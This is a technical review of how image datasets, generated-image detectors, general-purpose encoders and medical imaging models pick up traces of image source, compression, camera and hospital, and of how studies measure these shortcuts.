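The captions are the best evidence that content matters. A sentence about a dog drinking from a stream contains almost no information about the image file, although a captioning model may occasionally mention that a picture is blurry. The generated images also support this conclusion, because a single generator made all of them and any traces it left would appear in all three groups. The outlines are weaker evidence because a blurred photograph yields fewer edges than a sharp one.

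Content may also have been more useful than the volunteers' low score would indicate, because they may have needed more examples. When Zeng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o only 120 example captions per dataset, it identified the source of new captions 52.9% of the time. That is closer to the human score than to the 66.1% achieved by a classifier trained on captions of the same length.

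### Resolution as a marker of source

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of the accuracy to the original size of the images. DataComp has many small images, around 100 pixels across, while CC has more that are around 640. Liu and He had argued that their network could not directly exploit differences in resolution because it received every image as a square of 224 × 224 pixels.

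Even after images are resized to the same dimensions, a network can infer their original size from their sharpness. Stretching a 100-pixel image to more than twice its width makes it look soft, while shrinking a 640-pixel image to about a third of its width keeps it sharp.

To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks of different designs on the same three collections (84% to 87% accuracy) and showed them computer-generated textures with no meaningful content. One network assigned 808 of 1,000 textures to DataComp when they were 100 pixels wide, but only 226 when they were 640 pixels wide. At the larger size, its most common answer was CC, with 510. The other two networks behaved similarly. These changes with image size are good evidence that the networks use resolution. They don't show how much the networks rely on it for real photographs, because a network forced to choose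 a source for a meaningless texture has few other cues to use.

In a second experiment, they shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 × 224 to weaken the traces of the first resizing. The accuracy of one network fell from 84.2% to 70.9%. But some of that drop must come from losing real detail, and 70.9% is still more than twice the chance rate.

In the third experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou isolated what resizing destroys by resizing each image to 224 × 224 and back to its original size, then subtracting the result from the original. A network trained only on these residues scored 88.5%, higher than on the images themselves. The residues still show the shapes of objects, because subtracting a softened copy of a picture from the original leaves its fine edges. Saleknia and Sabokrou therefore go too far in treating the residues as pure resizing artifacts. Resolution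 probably still explains a good part of the score, because an image smaller than 224 pixels loses little on the round trip, and its almost blank residue is enough to identify it as small.

When Liu and He reduced all images to 64 × 64 pixels, accuracy was still 78.4%, which counts against resolution as the main explanation. Even a 100-pixel original has more detail than a 64-pixel image can hold, so the reduction should remove most of the softness from enlargement.

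The resizing experiments also show a weakness in the common safeguard of preprocessing every image the same way. The same step can leave different marks on images that were different to begin with, such as when it stretches one and shrinks another. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026), which applies the source test to three collections of breast X-rays, uses this safeguard to try to rule out preparation as an explanation for the differences between them.

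### Does clustering show that the content is similar?

Saleknia and Sabokrou also argue that the collections differ little in content and that trained classifiers greatly exaggerate the difference. They base this on a test that doesn't train on source labels. They run the images through DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder trained without labels, and reduce each embedding to 20 numbers. They then use the k-means algorithm to sort the images into three groups by similarity, and match the groups to the three datasets in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

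The method identified the source dataset with 47.0% accuracy, not far above the 33.3% expected by chance. It can find real categories, since it recovered the ten object types in a standard benchmark with 81.8% accuracy. But a linear probe trained on the same encoder's embeddings identified the source 66.9% of the time.

The gap arises because clustering finds only the largest differences among the images. Suppose two collections each contain equal numbers of dogs and cars, and every picture in the first collection, but none in the second, has snow on the ground. K-means with two groups would probably separate the dogs from the cars, so it would identify the source with 50% accuracy. A probe could learn to detect snow and classify every image correctly. Snow is content, so content would fully distinguish the collections even though clustering would show no difference between them. In the object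 benchmark, by contrast, the object types are the largest differences. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried between two and ten groups, and the match to the datasets stayed weak, but ten groups is still very coarse for the variety of photographs on the web.

Another of their experiments shows the limitation. They made sharper copies of DataComp images with an AI upscaler and tried to tell the copies from the originals. Clustering scored 50.0%, which is chance, and a linear probe scored 76.6%. They count this in favor of clustering because only the resolution differed, not the content. But it also shows that clustering can score at chance when the embeddings contain a difference that a simple probe detects. Clustering overlooks any difference that is small compared with the main variation, so it can miss differences in content as well as artifacts.

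The probe's 66.9% accuracy doesn't prove that the collections differ in content. The upscaling experiment shows that DINOv2's embeddings carry traces of resolution, and Ramos and colleagues also found camera and compression traces in them, so the probe may have used these traces. The captions avoid this problem. With one sentence per image, accuracy was 30 points above chance, compared with 49 points for the full images in the same study. The claim that these collections differ little in content is therefore hard to maintain, although Saleknia and Sabokrou are right that resolution is a strong cue.

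The accuracy doesn't divide neatly between captions and residues. Captions gave 30 points above chance and residues gave 55, a total of 85, but a perfect score is only 67 points above chance. The cues must overlap, as they would if small images tended to be product photographs. The balance also varies between fields. In chest X-rays, *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that source classifiers relied mainly on pixel intensity and texture, and hardly on anatomical shapes.

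### When the source is also the label

For most tasks, an image's source is only loosely related to its label. Detectors of AI-generated images are an exception, because their developers usually take the real images from one source and the generated images from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources then predicts the label perfectly.

In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined GenImage, a large benchmark with real pictures from ImageNet and fakes from eight generators. The real pictures are JPEG files, most of them lightly compressed, and the fakes are PNG files, which lose no detail. Several other benchmarks had the same mismatch. When the researchers compressed the fakes, detectors trained on GenImage began to label them as real.

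That could have happened because compression destroys the traces a generator leaves. Grommelt and colleagues therefore repeated the test on uncompressed real photographs, which have no such traces. One detector correctly labeled 80.5% of them as real, rising to 94.8% after the lightest compression tested and 100% after the heaviest. The detector was using compression as evidence that a picture was real.

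Image size was a second shortcut. Each generator produces pictures of a fixed size, and the detectors made more mistakes on real photographs close to the size of the fakes they had trained on. The researchers then trained new detectors on real and generated pictures with matching compression and similar sizes. Average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. But accuracy fell by about 7 points when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on fakes from another generator that produces images of the same size, probably because the earlier detectors had relied partly on size.

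Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, planted the compression shortcut on purpose. They trained one detector with compression on the real pictures only, one with compression on the fakes only, and a control with random compression on both. Each detector gives a score from 0 for "real" to 1 for "generated", so they measured the score shift

Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x),

where C is the detector's score and T compresses the image x. The table gives the average shift over a range of compression levels.

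| Compressed in training | Shift for real images | Shift for generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Generated images only | +0.62 | +0.25 |
| Both, at random | +0.08 | −0.03 |

Both biased detectors shifted their scores for all images toward the class that had been compressed in training. The control's scores moved slightly toward the middle from both sides, as expected if compression just made the images harder to judge.

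Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors with compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to grayscale, and all six showed bias. Compression pushed the scores of one detector, AIDE, toward "real" while its average accuracy rose, so a test of accuracy alone would have made it look robust. The cause is less certain than in the planted cases. AIDE's training data may not be the only reason, because AIDE relies partly on fine detail, which JPEG compression removes.

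Developers have since tried to remove the mismatch from the data. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a version of GenImage in which the fakes have roughly the same JPEG quality as the real pictures. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saves all images as JPEG files with identical settings. As with resizing, applying the same last step to every image doesn't remove differences in earlier processing. Grommelt and colleagues point out that a photograph that was already a JPEG file is compressed twice and a generated picture only once, which can leave a detectable difference. They avoided this in their own training set by choosing real pictures already saved at one quality setting and compressing only the fakes to match.

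The confound affects detectors less when they never train on the biased data. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested methods that compute a score from an existing model without learning from labeled fakes. Saving all the GenImage pictures as JPEG files changed the methods' AUC by at most 0.01. The format mismatch did affect the robustness test, where heavy compression had seemed to improve one method's AUC by 0.022. With matched files, the improvement fell to 0.011, and almost all of it came from a single generator.

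*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that the problem persists in a test collection where all the real images share one set of JPEG settings and all the fakes share another. A program could separate the two perfectly using the file headers alone. One detector's AUC of 0.996 on that collection could therefore reflect traces left by the generator, differences in compression, or both.

### What the test reveals about other models

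Researchers usually train a new network as the source classifier. Its success shows that the images contain marks of their origin, but it is not direct evidence about a model that someone else trained on those images to recognize animals or diagnose pneumonia. Checking an existing encoder for these marks requires a probe. Liu and He ran a probe on an encoder trained only on ImageNet, and the probe identified the source of YFCC, CC and DataComp images with 76.2% accuracy.

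Even then, the marks are useful as a shortcut only if source and label are correlated, as they were in the example of the two hospitals. High source accuracy is therefore most worrying when the label's frequency also varies between sources, which developers can check before training by tabulating labels by source. Accuracy near chance is reassuring if the classifier is powerful and has plenty of data, because another model would then find little in the images to reveal their source.

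Torralba and Efros also tested the consequences more directly by training classifiers to find cars in one dataset and testing them on others. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with cars above those without, fell from an average of 53.4% to 27.5%. A drop like this shows that something failed to transfer but doesn't identify what. The datasets may show cars from different angles, distinguish cars from other vehicles differently, or contain different pictures without cars. By contrast, Grommelt and colleagues could attribute their detector's behavior to compression because changing only the compression of each photograph changed the detector's answer.

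## Camera and compression traces in general-purpose image encoders

Detectors trained on GenImage had a single task, and file compression revealed the correct answers. Developers train general-purpose encoders to represent pictures of anything, which does not require information about the camera or the file. Ramos and colleagues still found such information in many of the 47 frozen encoders they probed, and then tested whether it interferes with recognizing what a picture shows.

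The encoders belong to three families, according to how they learned:

- Eleven label-supervised encoders (versions of ResNet, ViT and ConvNeXt) learned to name the category of each ImageNet photograph.
- Twelve self-supervised encoders (DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3) learned without labels or captions, by producing similar embeddings for differently altered copies of the same picture.
- Twenty-four caption-trained encoders (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP) learned to match pictures with their captions.

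The families also differ in training data. Caption-trained encoders learned from web collections such as LAION-2B, while most of the self-supervised encoders learned from the much smaller ImageNet-1k. A difference between families could therefore come from the data as well as the training method.

### What the probes recovered

To study processing traces, the researchers altered photographs from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, which covers plants and animals. Many of the changes are hard to see.

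| Property | Settings | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, each with two kinds of chroma subsampling | 16.7% |
| Sharpening | None, or one of two strengths | 33.3% |
| Resizing | Original size, half or double the width and height | 33.3% |
| Interpolation | Four formulas, used to change the size by up to 20% | 25% |

On ImageNet, caption-trained encoders could exceed 80% accuracy on compression, sharpening and resizing. Ramos and colleagues point out that this is more than four times the chance rate for compression. Interpolation was the hardest property for every family of encoders, though the best encoders still scored well above 25%. Self-supervised encoders generally did worst on all four properties.

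Among the label-supervised encoders, the ConvNeXt models scored close to the best caption-trained ones, so captions aren't necessary for strong traces. The ViT models, also trained on ImageNet-21k, mostly scored lower. The network design may explain the difference, but the ConvNeXt models also received larger images (384 pixels across, compared with 224), which preserve more of the fine detail that contains the traces.

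Probing for camera properties required photographs with known settings. The FlickrExif dataset has 356,459 of them, collected from the photo-sharing site Flickr by searching month by month from January 2000. On the dataset's accompanying page, *FlickrExif*, Ramos, Stojnic and colleagues recommend hiding the subject before probing, because night photographs, for example, may be associated with high ISO speeds.

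The conference version of the paper, from ICCV 2025, masked the central 90% of each photograph, while the revised version masks 95%. With the larger mask, all the caption-trained encoders exceeded 20% accuracy on the camera's maker, where chance is 11%. SigLIP was an exception in the conference version, where it and the self-supervised encoders scored much lower than the other caption-trained models. A larger mask leaves less of the image visible, so the change in mask size alone is unlikely to explain SigLIP's higher score in the revised version. The ranking of encoders on camera properties is therefore less settled than the ranking on processing, which involved no mask.

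These scores are also modest. In the conference version, most caption-trained encoders scored above 70% at telling smartphones from other cameras, where chance is 50%, but none reached 15% on exposure time, where chance is about 6%. A narrow border of pixels may contain little evidence of how long the shutter was open.

Ramos and colleagues therefore also probed ImageNet-ES, a set of ImageNet pictures that other researchers had rephotographed under different camera settings. Because the same subjects appear under different settings, they should reveal little about the settings, and no mask is needed. All three families scored well above chance on aperture, ISO speed and shutter speed. ImageNet-ES covers a much wider range of settings, with ISO speeds up to 12,800 instead of 3,200, so the differences may be plainly visible. Still, the result shows that self-supervised encoders retain some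 information about camera settings.

The traces also affect which pictures have similar embeddings, and this can be measured without a probe. Using unmasked FlickrExif photographs, the researchers found each picture's ten nearest neighbors and counted how many were taken with the same type of camera as that picture (smartphone or non-smartphone). In the conference version, the share was 58.6% to 70.1% for caption-trained encoders and at most 58.0% for the others. Some of this similarity must come from what the pictures show.

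### One query, four collections

Ramos and colleagues tested the effect on recognition with a k-nearest-neighbor classifier, so any sensitivity to compression must come from the embeddings. They kept the pictures the same and changed only the processing.

Suppose a classifier compares a photograph of a beagle (the query), saved at JPEG quality 75, with a collection of labeled pictures. The collection contains other beagles ("positives") and pictures of other things ("negatives"). The most similar beagle has a similarity of 0.80 to the query, and the most similar negative, a basset hound, has 0.76. Sharing the query's compression adds 0.10 to a picture's similarity. These numbers are invented, but the four setups are the ones in the study.

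| Setup | Quality of beagles | Quality of the rest | Nearest beagle | Nearest basset hound | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | 75 | 75 | 0.90 | 0.86 | Beagle |
| All-different | 95 | 95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | Beagle |
| Positives-same | 75 | 95 | 0.90 | 0.76 | Beagle |
| Negatives-same | 95 | 75 | 0.80 | 0.86 | Basset hound |

The usual robustness test resembles the all-different setup, with the labeled pictures in one condition and the test pictures in another. In the example, this lowers both similarities by the same amount, so the beagle's is still higher. The encoder appears robust, even though compression affects similarity more here than the difference between the two breeds does.

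The same reasoning applies to any picture. Let m be how much more similar the nearest positive is to the query than the nearest negative when all pictures have the same compression, and let δ be the similarity a picture gains when its compression matches the query's. A classifier that uses only the nearest neighbor is right when the positive's lead is above zero. That lead is m in both the all-same and all-different setups, so the all-different setup can't be used to detect δ, however large it is. The lead is m + δ in positives-same and m − δ in negatives-same, so the difference in accuracy between these two setups is the share of test pictures for which m lies between −δ and δ.

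Real encoders behave less regularly, because the bonus varies from picture to picture and heavier compression also removes some useful detail. In the study, accuracy in the all-different setup was typically slightly below the all-same baseline. A fifth setup, which gave each labeled picture a random setting, had about the same result.

The difference in accuracy between the positives-same and negatives-same setups was much larger for some encoders than for others. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation usually had almost no effect. Caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive, followed by some label-supervised encoders, mainly ConvNeXt. Self-supervised encoders changed least. The probing results showed the same order, which suggests that traces interfere most in the embeddings where they are most recoverable.

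The paper illustrates the effect with one query to a caption-trained ConvNeXt. In the baseline, four of the query's ten nearest neighbors showed the right category. That rose to eight when the positives shared the query's compression and fell to two when the negatives did. The example is not typical, because this encoder is one of the most affected. For comparison, Stojnić and colleagues reused the test in their 2026 follow-up and measured a gap of 2.7 percentage points for JPEG in a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet.

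### Finding the same object with another camera

To study camera traces, the researchers used PairCams, a set of 730 matched pairs of photographs they took with nine smartphones and seven older digital cameras. The flash was off, and exposure and white balance were set to automatic.

The task was to find the other photograph of the same object. If the query came from a smartphone, the right answer came from a digital camera, and the wrong answers came either all from digital cameras or all from smartphones. If they came from digital cameras, no photograph in the collection shared the query's camera type, so the comparison was neutral, much like the all-different setup. If they came from smartphones, only the wrong answers shared the query's camera type, as in negatives-same.

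Ramos and colleagues scored each encoder by recall@1, the share of queries for which the right photograph came first. All the encoders did worse when the wrong answers shared the query's camera type. The drop was largest for caption-trained encoders, whose recall could fall from nearly perfect to below 0.85. Self-supervised encoders were among the least affected.

In the harder condition, the encoder still finds the right photograph for 85% of queries (a recall of 0.85), so the paper overstates the result when it describes encoders as consistently failing. But the rise from almost no errors to roughly one in seven is substantial, since the two pictures show the same thing from the same angle and the task should be almost trivial. PairCams can't show which trace is responsible, because lens, sensor, resolution and the phone's automatic image processing all differ between the two groups.

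### When the extreme setups could arise

The positives-same and negatives-same tests are deliberately artificial. The researchers prepared a separate version of the labeled collection for each test picture, using that picture's correct label. A real collection would very rarely have one compression setting for every beagle and another for every other picture, and the measured link between compression and category in ImageNet is far weaker than that. Random settings are more realistic for an ordinary photo classifier, and they reduced performance only slightly.

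With only two classes, though, a single collection can produce both setups. Suppose all its sick patients come from one hospital and all its healthy ones from another. A new sick patient scanned at the first hospital is a positives-same case, and one scanned at the second is a negatives-same case. An 80/20 mix, as in the earlier hospital example, would produce a weaker version of the same effect, while GenImage was close to a complete split.

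Camera traces can skew retrieval even when the link between camera and subject is weaker still. For example, a museum might have photographed its collection years ago with one camera, while visitors search it with phones. If the archive also contains visitors' photographs of other objects, those can rank higher because they were taken with cameras similar to the one used for the query.

Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, tested a related effect on photographs that people had taken for their own purposes. The collection has 1,691 photographs of 306 bronze dwarf statues in Wrocław, Poland, and records who took each picture. The task was to name the statue in a query picture by finding the most similar other picture. Kargın hid all other pictures by the query's photographer and measured how much accuracy fell. Having fewer pictures to compare with also lowers accuracy, so a control removed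 pictures at random, leaving the same number overall and the same number of the correct statue. The table gives the accuracy loss beyond that of the control.

| Encoder | Loss in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 13.2 | 10.5 to 16.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 6.2 | 3.9 to 8.7 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 1.0 to 4.3 |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 | −0.3 to 3.7 |

The two caption-trained encoders lost more than the two self-supervised ones, as one would expect from the results of Ramos and colleagues. The original DINO is an exception, since it depended on the photographer at least as much as SigLIP 2 did. The effect is milder than in a negatives-same test because Kargın hid the photographer's pictures of wrong statues along with those of the right one.

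However, one photographer's pictures of a statue often come from a single visit, so they may share the weather, the angle and the people in the background as well as the camera. CLIP also started with the lowest accuracy of the four encoders, at 82.9% on the full collection compared with 93.1% for DinoV2. The same disturbance will cause more new errors in an encoder that scores right answers above wrong ones by a smaller margin. The results are consistent with the camera explanation but don't rule out these other explanations.

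Kargın also compared camera types directly. Queries taken on phones scored 15.6 points lower than other queries with CLIP and about 5 points lower with the other three encoders. Only 51 pictures came from phones, and they may show harder statues, so this is weak evidence at most.

### Why self-supervised encoders are less sensitive

Ramos and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from augmentations, the random changes that developers make to pictures during training. In self-supervised training, an encoder might receive one copy of a picture with altered colors and another that is blurred or gray, and it has to produce similar embeddings for both. Blurring removes the fine detail where compression and sharpening leave their marks. A trace that survives in only one copy doesn't help the encoder match the two, so training favors embeddings without it. Developers of caption-trained encoders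 typically change the pictures much less, so training doesn't push these encoders to discard the traces.

Some traces can survive even strong augmentation. Both augmented copies come from the same photograph, so anything about the camera that remains in both helps to match them. Stojnić and colleagues give this as the reason self-supervised encoders are still somewhat sensitive to these traces.

Existing encoder families differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle the question, so Ramos and colleagues trained their own caption models. They kept the network design and the dataset, YFCC15M, the same and trained with and without the color changes, grayscale conversion and blurring used to train DINOv2. They did this both from scratch and starting from a model already trained on LAION-2B.

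The augmentations greatly reduced both the accuracy of probes for processing traces and the effect of processing on recognition. The accuracy of probes for camera properties fell less, and less consistently. This makes sense, since blurring can erase a compression grid but not the effects of a long focal length.

The experiment kept the training method and data the same, so it is good evidence that augmentation can make a caption-trained encoder less sensitive. It is weaker evidence that augmentation explains the whole difference between the families, because SigLIP encodes less about JPEG compression than other caption-trained models even though its developers did not use heavy augmentation either. The gap between ConvNeXt and ViT within the label-supervised family also needs an explanation. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not pinpoint the source of the problem, since many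 training collections are private, developers don't always disclose how they trained their models, and retraining the largest encoders would cost too much.

The experiment also doesn't show why encoders pick up the traces. They may learn them as a shortcut, because certain cameras and settings go with certain captions. Or the traces may pass through the network simply because nothing in training removes them, as they might in a network with random weights. None of the 47 encoders was untrained, and including one that was would have helped to separate these explanations. If the shortcut explanation is right, sensitivity should rise when metadata and content are more strongly linked in the training data. The study did not test this, but Stojnić and colleagues later found such a rise.

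## Hospital, scanner and staining traces in medical models

In hospital data, the scanner can be much more closely linked to the diagnosis than the camera is to the subject in photo collections. Two X-ray studies from 2018 and 2019 showed how much this link can distort a model's apparent accuracy. More recent studies look for the same problem in encoders for microscope slides, often by checking whether images with similar embeddings share a diagnosis or only a hospital.

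### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a pneumonia detector would work at hospitals that had not supplied its training images. Their 158,323 chest X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

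Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's radiology reports also counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

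The researchers trained three networks, one on each of the two larger collections and one on both together. The table gives each network's AUC on new patients.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within the individual hospitals, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital alone. Most of its advantage on the pooled set came from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's. Ranking patients only by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. Because this ranking has only two scores, its AUC is the average of the share of images with pneumonia that came from Mount Sinai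 (about 91%) and the share of images without it that came from NIH (about 80%).

The pooled score alone doesn't prove that the network learned a shortcut. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images also scored higher on the pooled set (0.862) than within either hospital, and it couldn't have learned that NIH patients rarely have pneumonia because it had never seen an NIH image. It may have scored higher on the pooled set because Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker than NIH's.

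The pooled network's AUC of 0.815 in Indiana is well below its 0.931 on the internal test, but higher than either single-hospital network achieved in Indiana. Pooling the data may therefore have helped there, even though it made the internal test a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The comparison is uncertain because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

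Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital system each image came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but removing it would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided the network's final feature map of each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. These regions are not fully independent, since each also draws on the pixels around it.

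Training at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. Another network correctly identified whether images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department in all 6,254 test cases. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colors. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department.

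### Changing only the prevalence

Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia detector would use the hospital's traces by introducing a correlation between hospital and pneumonia. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two larger hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
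|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal AUC rose as the rates moved apart, whichever hospital had more cases. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. They must also have used other cues, because ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of only about 0.76 in the two most unequal groups.

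On the Indiana images, networks trained on each of the unequal groups scored lower than those trained on the balanced group, although the intervals overlap. A cue shared by every Indiana image could not change how a network ranks them. If the drop is real, either the networks must have learned less about the lungs, or some Indiana images must have looked more like those from the high-prevalence hospital than others did.

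### Hip fractures after matching

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) looked for these traces within one health system in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 Mount Sinai patients, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. They used an encoder trained on everyday photographs to turn each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, reduced these to ten, and then trained a probe for each patient and healthcare variable.

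They predicted 20 variables: fracture, five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 facts about the hospital's procedures. All 20 predictions were better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for telling apart the two most common scanner models, 0.98 for the manufacturer, 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture.

Some of these variables can't have affected the pixels. For instance, radiologists read each image after the scanner captured it, so the time they took can't have changed the image. The probe must have predicted reading time from something else, such as the scanner or the patient's condition.

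Badgeley and colleagues tested whether the fracture classifier relied on the other variables by changing the test set. They kept its 207 images with a fracture and matched each with one image without a fracture, using increasingly strict criteria.

| Images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| Picked at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
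| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the classifier did no better than guessing (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58). Its earlier success had depended almost entirely on variables associated with fracture. Matching on pain and falls also evened out the fracture rates between the two most common scanners, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 is not purely an effect of patients' symptoms.

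The design made it hard for the classifier to learn what a fracture looks like. The images were only 299 pixels across, and the training set had only 572 images with fractures. Reducing each embedding to ten numbers kept only the largest differences between images. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those numbers, and a fine crack in a bone would probably have contributed little to any of the ten.

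Confounding in hospital data doesn't always ruin a classifier, and matching need not lower the score of one that detects fractures directly. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching test on a second model, a hip fracture detector that William Gale and others had trained on Australian images, and its AUC was 0.99 before and after matching. This detector first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept the image at a higher resolution. It also had twice as many training images, 12% of which showed fractures. However, fewer variables were available for matching, so this test was less strict.

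When a model relies on patient variables, a doctor who uses it may count the same information twice. For example, the doctor may know about a recent fall that the model's score already reflects. In a simulation, Badgeley and colleagues combined the image score with the patient data as if the two were independent and got an AUC of 0.84. A model trained on both together reached 0.86.

### Counting neighbors in tissue encoders

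Encoders for tissue slides, often called pathology foundation models, mostly learn without labels from millions of small tiles. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) measured how strongly the medical center affects the embeddings of ten public encoders.

They took 2,000 tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumor slides from many institutions. The tiles covered five cancer types and five medical centers, though not every center supplied every type. For each tile, they found the 50 tiles with the most similar embeddings and counted how many had the same cancer type and how many came from the same center. Their robustness index divides one total by the other:

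R = (neighbors with the same cancer type) / (neighbors from the same center),

where both counts run over all 2,000 tiles. A value above 1 means that similar embeddings share a cancer type more often than a center.

Only Virchow2, an encoder trained on 3.1 million slides, had an index above 1 (1.2). The other nine scored below 1, including UNI2-h and the original Virchow at 0.93, UNI at 0.88, Phikon at 0.84 and Phikon-v2 at 0.74.

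The index compares the strength of two signals but doesn't measure how strong either one is, so an index of 1 is not in itself a sign of quality. In this collection, two tiles picked at random have the same chance of sharing a cancer type as of sharing a center, about 21%. An encoder that arranged the tiles at random would therefore score about 1, higher than nine of the ten real encoders.

A linear probe identified the center from these encoders' embeddings with 93.2% to 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. An index above 1 doesn't mean that the trace is gone, since the probe still identified the center 95.7% of the time for Virchow2. The gap between the two accuracies may overstate the problem, because some tiles contain too little distinctive tissue to identify the cancer type. The paper also doesn't state that tiles from the same slide were kept on one side of the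 train-test split, so some of the accuracy for centers may come from recognizing slides.

### Errors that come from the same center

De Jong and colleagues then tested whether the center contributes to wrong answers. When a k-nearest-neighbor classifier mislabels a tile, the neighbors responsible are easy to identify because they have the wrong label. The researchers restricted this analysis to breast and colon cancer, for which all five centers had supplied data. If the center had no effect, about a fifth of the responsible neighbors would come from the same center as the tile.

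Every encoder had a higher share than that. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbors with the wrong label came from the same center as the tile. For example, the classifier had matched a breast tumor with a colon tumor because the same institution had supplied both.

This result links the trace to specific mistakes, which a probe for the center can't do. But the analysis starts from the errors, so it doesn't show how many of them would disappear if the embeddings had no trace of the center. Some of the tiles may have been hard to classify anyway.

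The researchers also checked whether a linear classifier has the same weakness, since it could in principle ignore the medical center. It made more mistakes on the tiles that the nearest-neighbor classifier had misclassified because of the center. This is weaker evidence, because tiles that are difficult for any reason would produce the same overlap.

### PathoROB and the revised index

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, developed this work into PathoROB, a public benchmark covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centers. None of the 20 encoders they tested was fully robust. *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, the benchmark has about 100,000 tiles in four datasets, and the hospital could be predicted from the encoders' embeddings with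 88% to 98% accuracy.

PathoROB uses a revised index, which Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, restate as

RI = SO / (SO + OS).

SO is the number of neighbors with the same biological class from another center, and OS is the number with another class from the same center. The index omits neighbors that match on both class and center or on neither. It also excludes tiles from the same slide, because class and center would both make them similar.

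Suppose a tile has these 50 neighbors:

| | Same center | Other center |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer | 25 | 5 |
| Other cancer | 15 | 5 |

Under the first definition, 30 neighbors share the cancer and 40 share the center, so the index is 30/40 = 0.75. The revised definition leaves out the 25 neighbors that match on both, so the index is 5/(5 + 15) = 0.25. Those 25 add the same amount to the top and bottom of the first fraction, which pulls it toward 1. If 20 of them matched on neither, the first index would fall to 10/20 = 0.5, while the revised index would stay at 0.25.

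Changing the formula does not change which signal is stronger. When equal numbers of neighbors match on cancer alone and on center alone, the first index is 1 and the revised one is 0.5, and the change of formula can't move an encoder from below this balance point to above it. Yet UNI2-h scored 0.93 under the first definition, just below the balance point, and 0.80 under the revised one on PathoROB's TCGA images, well above it. This shift must come from the different selection of images and neighbors, so scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

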